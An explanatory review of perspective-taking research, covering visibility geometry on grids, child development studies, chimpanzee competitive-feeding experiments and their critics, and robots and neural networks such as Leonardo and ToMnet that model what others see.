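# Perspective-taking in artificial agents: testing whether they can infer what another agent sees

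## What it means to track what another agent sees

Perspective-taking is the ability to work out what another agent can see from its position, or how things look to it from there. Psychologists have studied it in children since the 1950s, and a well-known series of experiments in 2000 tested it in chimpanzees. Computer scientists have since adapted these tests for artificial agents, including simulated animals that learn by trial and error, robots, and models that work with images and text.

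In competitive feeding, a weaker animal, the subordinate, competes for food with a stronger rival, the dominant. The subordinate is the subject of the test. For example, the subject might stand at the western edge of a floor of seven by seven square cells, with the rival in the centre and a piece of food a few cells away. The rival takes any food it knows about and punishes the subject for going near it, so the subject gains only by taking food that the rival has not seen. The subject can see the whole floor, but the food looks the same whether or not the rival has seen it, so the subject also needs to know what the rival has seen.

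### The visual field

An agent's visual field is the set of places it can see. Five things determine it: where the agent stands, which way it faces, how wide an angle it can see, how far it can see, and which obstacles block its view. A visibility judgement is the yes-or-no answer to whether a given agent can see a given object.

The easiest case is an open floor and a rival that sees to any distance across 180 degrees, which means everything from its shoulders forward. Number the columns 1 to 7 from west to east and the rows 1 to 7 from south to north, and put the rival at (4, 4). Write its facing direction as a vector *f*, with (0, 1) for north and (1, 0) for east. Write *v* for the vector from the rival to the food, which is the food's position minus the rival's. The rival sees the food when

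*f* · *v* ≥ 0

The dot product *f* · *v* is the product of the two eastward components plus the product of the two northward components. It is positive when the angle between the rival's gaze and the food is less than 90 degrees, zero at 90, and negative beyond that.

| Rival faces | Food at | *v* | *f* · *v* | Does the rival see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (0, 1) | (6, 6) | (2, 2) | 2 | Yes |
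| North (0, 1) | (5, 1) | (1, −3) | −3 | No |
| East (1, 0) | (5, 1) | (1, −3) | 1 | Yes |
| North (0, 1) | (7, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 | Depends on the convention |

Food at (5, 1) is behind a rival that faces north but in front of one that faces east, so the rival can bring the food into view by turning from north to east without changing cells. Food at (7, 4) is directly to the side of a north-facing rival, so whoever builds the test has to decide whether the field of view includes the rival's own row. Replacing ≥ with > excludes that row. The choice matters on a floor this small because a north-facing rival in the centre sees 27 of the other 48 cells if its own row counts and 21 if it does not.

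If the field of view is narrower than 180 degrees, the test depends on the size of the angle as well as the sign of the dot product. For a field of α degrees, and *f* of length 1, the test becomes *f* · *v* / |*v*| ≥ cos(α/2). When α is 90, the threshold is about 0.71. For the north-facing rival, food at (5, 7) gives a value of 0.95 and falls inside the field, while food at (7, 5) gives 0.32 and falls outside, though a 180-degree field would include it. If the rival's range is also limited, |*v*| must be no greater than that limit.

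If food is at (4, 7), straight ahead of the north-facing rival, and a wall is added at (4, 6), the rival can no longer see the food. The dot product is still 3, because the formula uses only the rival's position, its facing direction and the food's position. It therefore gives the same answer with or without the wall, although the correct answer changes. A correct judgement requires checking line of sight, meaning whether anything opaque lies on the straight line from the rival to the food. A slanted line clips the corners of cells, so the designer also needs a rule for whether an opaque cell clipped in this way blocks the view.

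*APES* (Labash, Tampuu and colleagues, 2018) described a simulator that computes what agents can see in grid worlds. The user sets a vision angle between 0 and 360 degrees and a maximum distance, and a shadow-casting algorithm works out which cells are visible around obstacles. Obstacles can be walls, which block movement and sight, or water, which blocks only movement. An agent that assumed that every obstacle blocks sight would misjudge what a rival sees across water.

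Obstacles also matter because they separate visual perspective-taking from directional orienting. *Perspective-taking is spontaneous but not automatic* (O'Grady, Scott-Phillips and colleagues, 2020) reserves the first term for mentally representing another individual's visual field, and uses the second for just being aware of what lies in the direction the other is facing. On an open floor with a 180-degree field of view, the two always lead to the same answer, because the field contains whatever lies in that direction. The answers differ once a wall, a blindfold or a pair of opaque goggles blocks the view of the object. Experiments with all three on human adults have produced contradictory results, and O'Grady and colleagues attribute much of the contradiction to how relevant the instructions made the other's viewpoint seem.

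### Level 1 and Level 2

Everything so far concerns whether the rival sees the food. Developmental psychologists, following John Flavell, have distinguished this from how the food looks to the rival since the 1970s. At Level 1, a child understands that another person may not see what the child sees. At Level 2, the child also understands that the same thing can look different to two people. For example, a numeral on a table can look like a 6 from one side and a 9 from the other. Surtees, Butterfill and Apperly (2011) used this example with schoolchildren and adults in *Direct and indirect measures of Level-2 perspective-taking in children and adults*.

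In the review *Cognitive Development*, Flavell (1999) reports that by the early preschool years, children understand that a person sees an object if and only if the person's eyes are open, they are aimed in the object's general direction, and nothing blocks the view. This is close to the grid rule with the wall included.

*Level 1 perspective-taking at 24 months of age* (Moll and Tomasello, 2006) tested how early children act on an understanding of what another person can see. An adult played with a child and two toys, then left the room. A second experimenter put one toy in the open and the other behind an upturned bucket, where the child could see it but the adult would not be able to. The adult returned, looked at both places, complained that he could not find the toy and asked for help. He had looked straight at the toy in the open and kept searching, so he presumably wanted the other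 one. When 24-month-olds handed over a single toy, they chose the hidden one 67% of the time, compared with 40% in a control condition where the adult asked for a toy without searching. The 18-month-olds chose the hidden toy 38% of the time in both conditions.

The younger children's failure is harder to interpret than the older ones' success. The task also requires a child to infer what an adult is looking for from how he searches, and an 18-month-old might understand what he can see but fail to make that inference. Moll and Tomasello had a similar problem in their pilot studies, where the adult asked for "that" and children did not reliably pick the toy he could see. They suspected that the odd request had confused the children. Children do well on other Level 1 tasks, such as hiding an object from an adult, at around two and a half, though most studies have not tested younger children.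 Some experiments that measure where infants look suggest that they are sensitive to what others can see as early as 12 to 15 months.

On most tests, children show Level 2 perspective-taking later than Level 1. In the turtle task, a child sits across a table from an adult, with a drawing of a turtle lying flat between them, right side up for the child. When asked how the adult sees it, children of about four and a half and older answer "upside down", while younger ones mostly give their own view. But in *How Does It Look?*, Moll and Meltzoff (2011) found that 36-month-olds could pass a Level 2 test. An adult looked at one of two blue objects through a yellow filter, which made it look green to her. When she asked for "the green one", the children tended to choose that object, although it looked blue to them.

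To explain the gap of more than a year, Moll, Meltzoff and colleagues (2012), in *Taking Versus Confronting Visual Perspectives in Preschool Children*, proposed that three-year-olds can take another person's view but cannot compare it with their own. They asked the same children directly what colour a picture of a dog looked to the child and what colour it looked to the adult. Only 3 of the 27 children got both answers right. The earlier game may have confused some of them, since the adult had just been calling the picture green. But in a follow-up study, three-year-olds also failed when they could answer by pointing to colour samples. With the same materials, children can appear to reach Level 2 at three or at four and a half, depending on what the experimenter asks them to do with the other person's view.

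The two levels also require different processes. *It's Not You, It's Me* (Samuel, Cole and Eacott, 2022), a review of the research on adults, points out that a simple visibility question can be answered by drawing a line from the other's eyes and checking that nothing interrupts it. Adults seem to do something like this. In one experiment, the further an object was from a doll, the longer they took to judge whether the doll could see it. Appearance questions usually require more, such as imagining oneself in the other's place or mentally rotating the scene. But someone who already knows that an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 can answer from the other person's position alone, without mental rotation.

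Competitive feeding on a grid tests only Level 1 perspective-taking, because the food is a mark in a cell and has no front or back.

### From seeing to knowing to believing

In competitive feeding, the subject often needs to track what a rival saw earlier as well as what it sees now, because both affect what the rival knows. A rival that watched the food being placed and then turned its back no longer sees the food but still knows where it is.

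Suppose an experimenter puts food in one cell and may later move it to another. A rival that saw the food in its current cell is informed, and one that never saw the food is uninformed. A rival that saw the food in the first cell but missed the move is misinformed. It has a false belief about where the food is and will probably go to the wrong cell. If it then sees that the first cell is empty, it loses the false belief without learning where the food went.

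The subject needs different information in each of these cases. To judge what the rival sees now, it needs only the present scene. To tell an informed rival from an uninformed one, it also needs a record of what was in the rival's view earlier, which can be as simple as a yes or no. To predict where a misinformed rival will go, it has to keep track of a false location alongside the real one without confusing the two.

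Children seem to master these steps roughly in that order. In the standard false-belief test, a character puts an object in one box and leaves, and someone then moves it to another box. Asked where the character will look on returning, three-year-olds tend to name the box where the object really is, while four- and five-year-olds tend to name the first box. Flavell reports that children fail and pass Level 2 tests at the same ages, and that there is some evidence that children who do well on one test do well on the other.

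Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020) reviewed work on primates, children, patients and adults in *Knowledge before belief*, and concluded that children represent what others know before they represent what others believe, and that nonhuman primates attribute knowledge but not belief. Some researchers have inferred that children already understand false beliefs at age two from where they look while waiting for a person to act, but that evidence has weakened. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated one of the most cited of these experiments with 160 children aged 24 to 26 months, following the original films and procedure as closely as possible, and found no evidence that the children anticipated the person's action.

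Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and to use those states to predict behaviour. The states include seeing, knowing, believing, wanting, intending and feeling, so perspective-taking is a small part of theory of mind. On one account that Flavell describes, it is also an early part, because two-year-olds understand that people are connected to things by wanting, fearing or seeing them, and only later understand that people have mental representations of the world that can be wrong. Researchers disagree about whether an animal or a program that passes a test of what another agent sees is attributing any mental state at all.

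### Putting the test to an artificial agent

A grid world suits this kind of test because the experimenter knows exactly what each agent can see. The complete state of the world, *s*, includes every position, facing direction and wall. Each agent *i* receives only an observation *O*ᵢ(*s*), where the observation function *O*ᵢ keeps what lies in that agent's visual field and blanks out the rest. Computer scientists call this partial observability. The subject has to infer from its own observation whether the food appears in the rival's.

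The designer also chooses how to describe places to the subject. Allocentric encoding uses a fixed map with north always at the top, while egocentric encoding describes everything as ahead of, behind, or to the left or right of the subject. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) compared the two in a competitive-feeding task on an open grid, where both animals had a 180-degree field of view. When the subject steps and turns, the allocentric input changes mainly in the subject's own position and facing direction. In the egocentric input, the subject stays fixed at the centre and everything else shifts and turns around it. The allocentric scheme gives the rival's facing direction as north, south, east or west, while the egocentric scheme gives it as towards the subject, the same way as the subject, or to the subject's left or right. Either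 scheme can carry the facts needed to judge visibility, but they may differ in how hard those facts are to extract.

The subject is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and it is commonly trained for this task in one of two ways. In supervised learning, the network gets many scenes, each with the right answer ("the rival sees the food" or "the rival does not"), and training adjusts the numbers until its answers match. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts without being given the answer, collects rewards and penalties, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time. It might learn to approach food behind the rival's back because doing so has brought rewards before.

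An agent also loses sight of things as it moves. If it turns away from the rival on its way to the food, its current observation no longer shows which way the rival was facing. Designers therefore often give the agent a recurrent memory, a part of the network that carries information from one time step to the next. The best-known kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Labash and colleagues used.

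Memory and navigation are auxiliary demands, which are abilities a test requires but is not meant to measure. Flavell notes that some psychologists attribute young children's failures on false-belief tests to limited memory or to difficulty holding back an obvious answer. For example, a child who has just found crayons in a candy box may blurt out "crayons" when asked what another child would expect to find there. Similarly, an artificial agent may judge correctly that the rival cannot see the food but then get lost on the way to it, and so receive the same score as an agent that never made the judgement.

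Researchers can look inside a network in a way they cannot with a child. They can train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to read some fact from the network's internal activity, such as whether the rival sees the food. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. Ablation is a more direct test of use. Researchers remove or disable something, such as a layer of the network or one of its inputs, and measure how behaviour changes. If an agent chooses just as well after losing all information about which way the rival faces, it was not using that information to choose.

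## Chimpanzee experiments and the objection that simple rules explain them

In the 1990s, most experiments on whether chimpanzees understand what others see gave negative results. In one set of studies, chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people. They usually begged from the person facing them when the other's back was turned, but chose at random when one had a bucket over his head. The task relied on chimpanzees expecting someone to hand them food, but chimpanzees rarely hand food to each other. They mostly compete for food that one animal can keep to itself, so Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and their colleagues turned the test into a competition.

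### Competing for hidden food

Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (conspecifics are members of the same species), put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee in cages on opposite sides of a third cage. They raised both doors a little, so that each animal could watch a person set out two pieces of food and see the other animal looking. In the main test, one piece lay in the open and the other lay on the subordinate's side of a small opaque barrier, so the subordinate could see both pieces but the dominant could see only the one in the open. The researchers then opened both doors.

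Dominants took nearly all the food they could see and reach. Subordinates took significantly more of the hidden pieces than of the visible ones. This preference disappeared when the experimenters used a transparent barrier instead. According to *Chimpanzee social cognition* (Call, 2001), these chimpanzees had never encountered a transparent barrier while competing with each other, so they could not have learned from earlier contests that it was useless as cover.

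A subordinate might wait to see where the dominant is heading and go the other way. To prevent this, the experimenters gave subordinates a small head start, and on some trials they kept the dominant's door shut until the subordinate had chosen. They also considered whether a dominant's stare at food might scare others off. In a separate control, they put food on the dominant's side of one of two barriers, where only the dominant could see it. If the dominant's stare or posture marked the spot, subordinates should have headed for that barrier or avoided it, but they chose between the two at random.

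*Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) then tested whether subordinates keep track of what a dominant saw earlier. The experimenters used one piece of fruit and two opaque cloth bags as barriers. The bags stood two metres from the subordinate's door but one metre from the dominant's, which made the contest harder for the subordinate. The fruit was always on the subordinate's side of a bag, and the subordinate always watched the whole procedure. The experimenters varied whether the dominant's door was open.

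| Condition | What the experimenters did | What the dominant saw |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Put food behind one barrier | Nothing |
| Control for uninformed | Put food behind one barrier | The placing |
| Misinformed | Put food behind one barrier, then moved it to the other | The placing but not the move |
| Control for misinformed | Put food behind one barrier, then moved it to the other | The placing and the move |

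The dominant's door was then shut in every condition until the subordinate had started to enter the middle cage, so when the subordinate chose, it always saw two barriers, a piece of fruit and a closed door. Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings with dominants, and each pair went through every condition four times. In both comparisons, eight of the nine subordinates got more food when the dominant lacked accurate information, and the ninth did equally well either way. Their results did not change over the four sessions, so they do not seem to have learned the right response during the experiment.

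However, the amount of food a subordinate gets also depends on what the dominant does. A misinformed dominant tends to go to the wrong barrier, which leaves the food to the subordinate even if the subordinate ignores what the dominant knows. How often subordinates approached is a better measure. They held back significantly more often from an informed dominant than from an uninformed one, and sometimes stayed in their own cage for the full 30 seconds, looking across at the closed door. They also held back more often from an informed dominant than from a misinformed one, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The evidence that chimpanzees distinguish informed from uninformed rivals is therefore stronger than the evidence that they distinguish informed from misinformed ones. Even a clear result for misinformed rivals would not show that chimpanzees attribute false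 beliefs, because a subordinate could succeed just by noting that the rival had not seen the food in its present place.

In a second experiment, a dominant chimpanzee watched the food being hidden, and on half the trials the experimenters replaced that chimpanzee with another dominant that had seen nothing. Subordinates got more food when competing against the replacement. This counts against a rule based only on the sequence of doors opening and closing, since that sequence was much the same whichever dominant competed.

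In a third experiment, the dominant saw the experimenters hide only one of two pieces of food. Subordinates failed to show a reliable preference for the other piece. Many dominants had started to follow the subordinate to whichever barrier it approached, which they did on 34% of trials, and what such a rival has seen makes little difference. Hare and colleagues also suggest that keeping track of two pieces may have overloaded the subordinates' memory. Either problem would be an auxiliary demand, but the experiment cannot rule out the simpler explanation that the chimpanzees were not tracking what the dominant knew.

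### The attempt to repeat the result

Daniel Povinelli, whose Louisiana laboratory had produced many of the earlier negative results, tested seven of his own chimpanzees with Rosalyn Karin-D'Arcy. In *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* (2002), they argued that the food a subordinate ends up with doesn't show whether it considered the dominant's view, because the dominant usually takes the visible piece and often leaves only the hidden one. Only the subordinate's first choice, made before the dominant enters, can show this. In the 2000 study, two experimenters had also recorded first approaches, but they judged these by eye and agreed on an answer, with no video to check it against. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli filmed their trials and scored which piece the subordinate reached for first.

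By the end of a trial, their subordinates had also kept the hidden piece more often than the visible one. But the subordinates' first reaches showed no overall preference. Three of the six leaned towards the hidden food and three towards the visible. Many had been reluctant to choose, apparently out of fear, so the experimenters ran a version in which subordinates reached through a slot in a transparent door. The subordinates then chose on 97% of trials, but they still didn't prefer the hidden piece.

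Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also tested another explanation, that subordinates had learned to feed at the edges of a space and next to objects because dominants claim whatever lies in the open. To separate this from perspective-taking, they turned the barrier sideways, so that the food was beside it but in full view of the dominant. Five of the six subordinates favoured the food beside the sideways barrier, compared with four when the barrier hid the food. The preference was slight and did not hold up when they repeated the experiment, so they concluded that neither explanation accounted for their data. With only six subordinates, the experiments could easily have missed a modest preference of either kind.

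The cage in the original experiments measured 3 by 3 metres, while the Louisiana arena measured 2.6 by 1.8 metres. The pieces of food were also closer together in Louisiana, because a preprint had given the wrong distance. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello replied in 2007 that in a small space, a subordinate with a head start can safely grab either piece, so it has no reason to consider what the dominant sees.

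*Gaze-following and awareness of visual perspective in chimpanzees* (Harrison and Trafton, 2009) describes how the experimenters tested this by moving the food. They placed two barriers at opposite sides of a cage of about 2.5 by 2.6 metres, with one piece of food hidden behind one barrier and a visible piece on top of the other. Both pieces were next to an object, so a liking for food near objects could not easily explain a preference between them. Subordinates chose at random when the barriers were midway between the two doors, but preferred the hidden piece by almost two to one when the barriers were half a metre closer to the dominant. The experimenters counted only reaches made before the dominant had approached either barrier, which answers the Louisiana objection about scoring.

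This is good evidence that the preference exists, and it suggests a plausible reason the Louisiana experiments did not find it. It also means a negative result in competitive feeding is weak evidence unless the subordinate would lose something by ignoring what the rival can see.

### Why better controls do not settle the matter

Even if subordinates reliably prefer food that a dominant cannot see, they may not be thinking about seeing. A chimpanzee cannot observe another's seeing directly, so it has to rely on visible cues, such as which way the dominant faces or whether a barrier stands between the dominant and the food. Suppose the dominant is facing the food and the subordinate stays away. The subordinate may have taken the dominant's perspective, inferring that the dominant sees the food and will therefore go for it. Or it may have followed a behaviour rule, predicting that the dominant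 will go for the food just from the direction the dominant faces, perhaps because dominants have attacked the subordinate in similar situations before.

Any cue that a perspective-taker could use to infer what a rival sees could also trigger a simple rule, so changing the cue would affect a perspective-taker and a rule-follower in the same way. Removing the cue does not help, because the perspective-taker then has nothing to infer from. Controls like those of 2000 and 2001 can rule out a particular rule, such as "go where the dominant is not heading", but a critic can always propose another. The rule "avoid food that this dominant was facing when someone put it there" explains most of the 2001 results, including those from the experiment in which a different dominant replaced the first. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk suggested a similar explanation, the evil eye hypothesis, in which a subordinate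 imagines a line from the dominant's eyes to the food and avoids food that the line reaches.

Researchers who credit chimpanzees with perspective-taking have made two main replies. The first is that the rules are ad hoc. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, point out that each rule covers only some of the findings, and that critics seldom have concrete evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn it. The second, from Andrew Whiten, is that an animal needs fewer links if it combines cues into one internal state, which he calls an intervening variable. If five cues can each affect four actions, linking cues directly to actions takes 5 × 4 = 20 links. Linking them through a state such as "the dominant sees the food" takes only 5 + 4 = 9. The state would also let an animal apply a newly learned cue to all four actions at once.

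Economy is a reason to expect some internal state between cue and action, but it does not show what the state represents. A state representing "there is a clear line from the dominant's eyes to the food" would save just as many links between cues and actions as one representing "the dominant sees the food". Call takes a middle position, that chimpanzees have general knowledge about seeing that they can use in new situations, but that this need not include any insight into what seeing is like for another animal. Hare and colleagues similarly credit them with Level 1 perspective-taking but not Level 2. These positions are closer to the critics' than the papers' titles suggest.

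A false-belief test may not be a better way to settle the question. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, a study of the same question in birds, notes that the clearest versions of that test depend on language and that it tests for a more advanced ability. An animal could understand seeing and still fail it.

### The goggles test

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test in which no visible cue shows whether a person can see, and Povinelli and Vonk later refined it. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from outside, except that one has a red rim and the other a blue rim. The wearer can see through one pair but not the other. Two people then put on the goggles, and the chimpanzee can beg from either. It has never seen anyone act while wearing them, so it can't have learned how people in each pair behave. If it begs from the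 person who can see, it has presumably used its own experience to work out what the other person experiences.

Few researchers have tried this test. Vonk and Povinelli used buckets with see-through or opaque visors and got a negative result. In *The goggles experiment* (2015), Karg, Schmelz and colleagues ran two versions at a sanctuary in Uganda. In the first, 25 chimpanzees learned that one hand-held mask was see-through and another was not. An experimenter then held a mask to her face and turned towards an object. The chimpanzees looked at the object on about 60% of trials, whichever mask she seemed to be using. Human infants aged 18 months had passed a very similar test with blindfolds.

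In the second, competitive version, an experimenter sat opposite the chimpanzee with a box of food on each side of her, and pulled the food back if she saw a hand reaching in. One box had an opaque lid, and the other had a lid of fine black mesh. The chimpanzee could see through the mesh when the lids were raised. When they were closed, both lids looked opaque from its side, but the experimenter could still see through the mesh. The 18 chimpanzees chose the box with the opaque lid about 56% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference (p = 0.036). When the experimenter left the room, they chose the two boxes about equally often. They did not improve over 24 trials, even though they could get food only from the opaque box, so they probably did not learn the preference during the test.

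In training, the same animals had reached at least 83% correct when the experimenter's body was turned towards one box. They had practised that task for about six sessions, so the comparison is not fair, but it suggests that their own past experience guides them much less strongly than a visible cue does. Only six of the 18 chose the opaque box more than half the time both in this condition and in an easier one with an ordinary transparent lid, and none of the six was reliably above chance individually.

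A later study by Fumihiro Kano and colleagues supports the positive result. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) summarises the experiment. Two groups of great apes first handled a barrier that was either opaque or see-through from close up. They then watched a video in which a person stood behind the barrier while someone else moved an object. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque were more likely to look in advance at the place where the person would wrongly expect the object to be. However, Kampis and colleagues could not replicate anticipatory-looking results of this kind in two-year-olds.

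Dogs failed the test when Lonardo and colleagues ran it with two tunnels, one with a transparent screen inside and one with an opaque screen. The dogs first explored both tunnels. Most later went first to the transparent one when they wanted to watch a person on the other side, so they remembered which was which. But they did not use this knowledge to judge what the person could see through the tunnels. In other experiments, dogs respond to whether a person's eyes are open and whether something blocks the person's view. An animal can therefore be good at reading visible cues and still fail when only its own experience gives the answer. The goggles test can separate these two abilities only if an animal can have one without the other.

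A chimpanzee could still pass the test by learning that a line of sight can pass through the mesh lid and then applying the evil eye rule. Karg and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the chimpanzee would have to picture the lid as it is from the experimenter's side, which conflicts with how it looks from the chimpanzee's own side. They regard this as close to Level 2 perspective-taking. Critics such as Gergely Csibra want further evidence that the animal treats seeing as giving the other individual a representation of the object, and not just as a physical relation between eyes and things. The goggles test excludes rules learned from watching others, but it was not designed to settle that question.

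### Controlling what the subject has learned

Derek Penn and Povinelli proposed another way to avoid the problem in a 2007 paper arguing that there was no evidence of theory of mind in non-human animals. Their design is a competitive feeding experiment that restricts what the subject can learn before the test. The subject first learns alone how to get the food. It then competes with a rival that is always informed. Finally, it meets new combinations of events, in which the rival has missed something.

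Suppose box A holds a large piece of food and box B a small one, and an informed rival always takes the large piece. In the second stage, the subject learns to take the small one. In the third stage, the experimenter swaps the two pieces while the rival's view is blocked. The rival still expects the large piece in A and goes there. A subject that has learned only "take the small piece" also goes to A and runs into the rival. A subject that tracks what the rival saw goes to B and gets the large piece. Training could not have taught the subject this choice, because every rival it met there was informed. The subject's first choices matter most, because after a few rewarded trials it could learn a rule for the new cases too.

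Experiments with chimpanzees control only what happens in the laboratory. An adult chimpanzee has years of experience with rivals that were looking elsewhere, and nobody has a record of what it learned from them. Researchers can control and record an artificial agent's entire training history, which is one reason grid-world versions of these tests are attractive.

### What models add

A computer model can show how little an animal would need to behave as the chimpanzees did. Harrison and Trafton used ACT-R, a system for simulating cognition, to model both the dominant and the subordinate chimpanzee from the 2007 experiment. An ACT-R model has a set of if-then rules, each with a number for how useful it has been. The model tends to apply the most useful rule that fits the situation, and rewards and punishments adjust the numbers.

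The subordinate had two strategies. It could run for the food at once, or it could first search along the line from the dominant's head to the food, and go only if it found a barrier on that line. Checking took about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds longer. Food was worth 4 points and a blow from the dominant cost 8. If both animals went for the same piece, the chance of a blow was 0.1 when the food was near the subordinate and 0.9 when it was far away. Assuming that the subordinate gets the food whenever it escapes a blow, and ignoring the cost of time, a contested run for the food is worth on average

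near: 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 8 = 2.8

far: 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 8 = −6.8

So running is the better choice when the food is near, and checking is worth the delay when it is far. After 60 practice trials, most of the 1,000 simulated subordinates had learned this. Together they reproduced the chimpanzees' pattern closely (R² = 0.96). They showed no clear preference when the food was near and preferred the hidden piece when it was far. Harrison and Trafton chose the probabilities and the size of the punishment after trying various values, which makes the close fit less impressive, but they found the same overall pattern across a wide range of probabilities.

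The model learned when to check the dominant's line of sight, but Harrison and Trafton had built in the check itself. They describe it as Level 1 perspective-taking. A critic could equally call it the evil eye rule written as a program, since nothing in it represents the dominant's experience. Their earlier version, which mentally transformed the scene to match the dominant's position, learned the same pattern, but each transformation took two to four times as long as the line check. When both methods were available, the model consistently learned to favor the line check. They concluded that competitive feeding is unlikely to reveal full perspective-taking even in an animal capable of it, because the animal has no reason to use that ability in the task.

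Horschler and colleagues (2023) compared seven models against data from primate experiments. The model that fitted best was more sophisticated than a simple rule but less sophisticated than a human-like theory of mind. The data were also compatible with primates having a human-like model of other minds but using it only about a third of the time.

Choice data can look the same whether a subject sometimes judges what its rival sees or always follows a crude cue. If a subject judges the rival's view perfectly on a fraction *p* of trials and picks one of two pieces at random on the rest, it chooses correctly on (1 + *p*)/2 of trials. When *p* is one third, that is 67%, or two to one, roughly the preference in the 2007 experiment when the food was far away. Karg's 56% corresponds to a *p* of only 0.12. But a subject that always followed a crude cue would also score 67% if the cue was right two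 times out of three. More trials of the same kind would give a more precise percentage without showing which strategy produced it. An experimenter would need situations in which the crude cue gives the wrong answer, and would have to know what the subject had learned beforehand.

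## Robots and observer networks that predict from another's view, 2005 to 2021

The designers of a hand-built robot write the procedure it uses to judge what a person can see, so others can inspect that procedure directly. Roboticists began writing such procedures in the early 2000s, mainly so that robots could interpret spoken requests. People often describe things from their own position or the listener's, and switch between the two without warning. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory analysed about 4,000 utterances by two astronauts and a ground controller training for a space station assembly task. *Using Computational Cognitive Models to Improve Human-Robot Interaction* (Schultz, 2007) reports that the astronauts changed their frame of reference about every other utterance. About a quarter of the time, they had to take someone else's perspective or get someone else to take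 theirs.

### Robots with perspective-taking built in

Suppose an astronaut says "Pass me the wrench" to a robot that can see two wrenches, but the astronaut can see only one. People in the robot's position tend to pass the wrench they know the speaker can see. *Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots* (Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues, 2005) described a robot that solved a series of perspective-taking problems using Polyscheme, a cognitive architecture, which is a general program for modelling human reasoning. Polyscheme can simulate the scene as the robot would perceive it from another position, then apply the robot's ordinary reasoning about space and objects inside the simulation (Sofge, Perzanowski and colleagues, 2004, *Cognitive Tools for Humanoid Robots in Space*).

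*Which One?* (Ros, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2010) describes one way for a robot to judge what a person can see. The robot keeps a three-dimensional model of the scene, including the person. To judge whether the person can see a box, it draws the view from the person's position twice, first with only the box and then with everything else in place, and compares how much of the box appears in each image. If the box covers 1,000 pixels on its own and 300 when a teddy bear stands in front of it, the visibility ratio is 0.3. The robot counts the box as visible only if the ratio is above a set threshold. It also repeats the calculation with the modelled person's head turned towards the box, since people can easily move their heads. If several objects still fit the person's request, the robot asks for another detail, such as the colour.

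Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues (2006), in *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations*, went from what a person sees to what a person believes. Their humanoid robot, Leonardo, keeps one set of beliefs about nearby objects for itself and another for the person it is working with. The same program updates both sets, but with different inputs. If *O* is the set of the robot's current observations, the person's set receives only

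*O*′ = {*P*(*o*) : *o* ∈ *O* and *V*(*o*) = 1}

*V*(*o*) is 1 if the person can see the thing observed and 0 otherwise. The program determines this using a cone based on the person's position and orientation, and treats anything behind a known obstacle as invisible. *P* converts the observation to the person's frame of reference. For someone facing the robot across a table, the robot's left becomes the person's right.

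Since the person's set changes only when *V* is 1, it can go out of date. In one example, the person sees a lit button, which then moves behind a barrier and turns off. The program now stores the button as off in Leonardo's own beliefs but still on in its model of the person's beliefs, which are now false.

Breazeal and colleagues used this to help Leonardo learn from a flawed lesson. A person tried to teach the robot to turn on all the buttons, but two of the four were behind barriers where only the robot could see them. The lesson fitted the goal "turn on every button" from the person's view, but "turn on the buttons we can both see" from the robot's. The program detected the conflict, and Leonardo pointed to a hidden button with a questioning expression. The person took down the barrier and confirmed that the hidden buttons counted too. Breazeal and colleagues demonstrated this but reported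 no success rate.

These robots show that a correct visibility rule helps a machine interpret requests and lessons, but they don't show whether a machine could learn the rule. Leonardo learned what the button task was, but its designers supplied the cone of vision, the treatment of barriers and the second set of beliefs. If they had left out barriers, Leonardo would not have learned to account for them from lessons about buttons. Sofge and colleagues listed learning as future work.

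### Machine Theory of Mind

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to observe agents in grid worlds and predict their behaviour, without giving it any rule about what other agents see. It trained on many different agents, so it could learn what they had in common and how to adjust its predictions to a new agent after a few episodes. Learning how to learn about new cases is called meta-learning.

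ToMnet has three parts. The character net takes records of an agent's past episodes and turns each into a short list of numbers. It adds these lists together to form a summary of the agent, *e*_char. The mental state net takes the agent's moves so far in the current episode, along with *e*_char, and produces a second summary, *e*_mental. The prediction net combines both summaries with the current state of the grid, *x*. It outputs a probability for each possible next move, for each object the agent might take, and for the cells where the agent will spend its time. For the next move *a*, training reduces the loss

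−log π̂(*a* | *x*, *e*_char, *e*_mental)

where π̂ is the probability that ToMnet gave to the move the agent actually made.

The grids had 11 by 11 cells, with walls in random places, four objects and a subgoal. The agents were themselves neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each got one point for reaching the subgoal and another for taking its preferred object. Taking any of the four objects ended the episode, so the best plan was to visit the subgoal first. Rabinowitz and colleagues used three types of agent:

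| Type of agent | What it receives | Memory | What ToMnet learned to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Only its own last action and reward | Yes | It goes straight until it hits a wall, then turns |
| Sighted, without memory | The 5 by 5 cells around it | No | It takes whatever objects it comes across |
| Sighted, with memory | The 5 by 5 cells around it | Yes | It explores and looks for the subgoal |

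ToMnet was trained on 120 agents and tested on 120 others. Rabinowitz and colleagues made each group from only 30 trained networks by relabelling the objects, so the test agents were new individuals of familiar types. Without the character and mental state nets, ToMnet gave the correct next move a typical probability of about 0.33 (an average loss of 1.12). With both nets, the probability rose to about 0.48 (a loss of 0.73). ToMnet also separated the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls clockwise and one that followed them anticlockwise.

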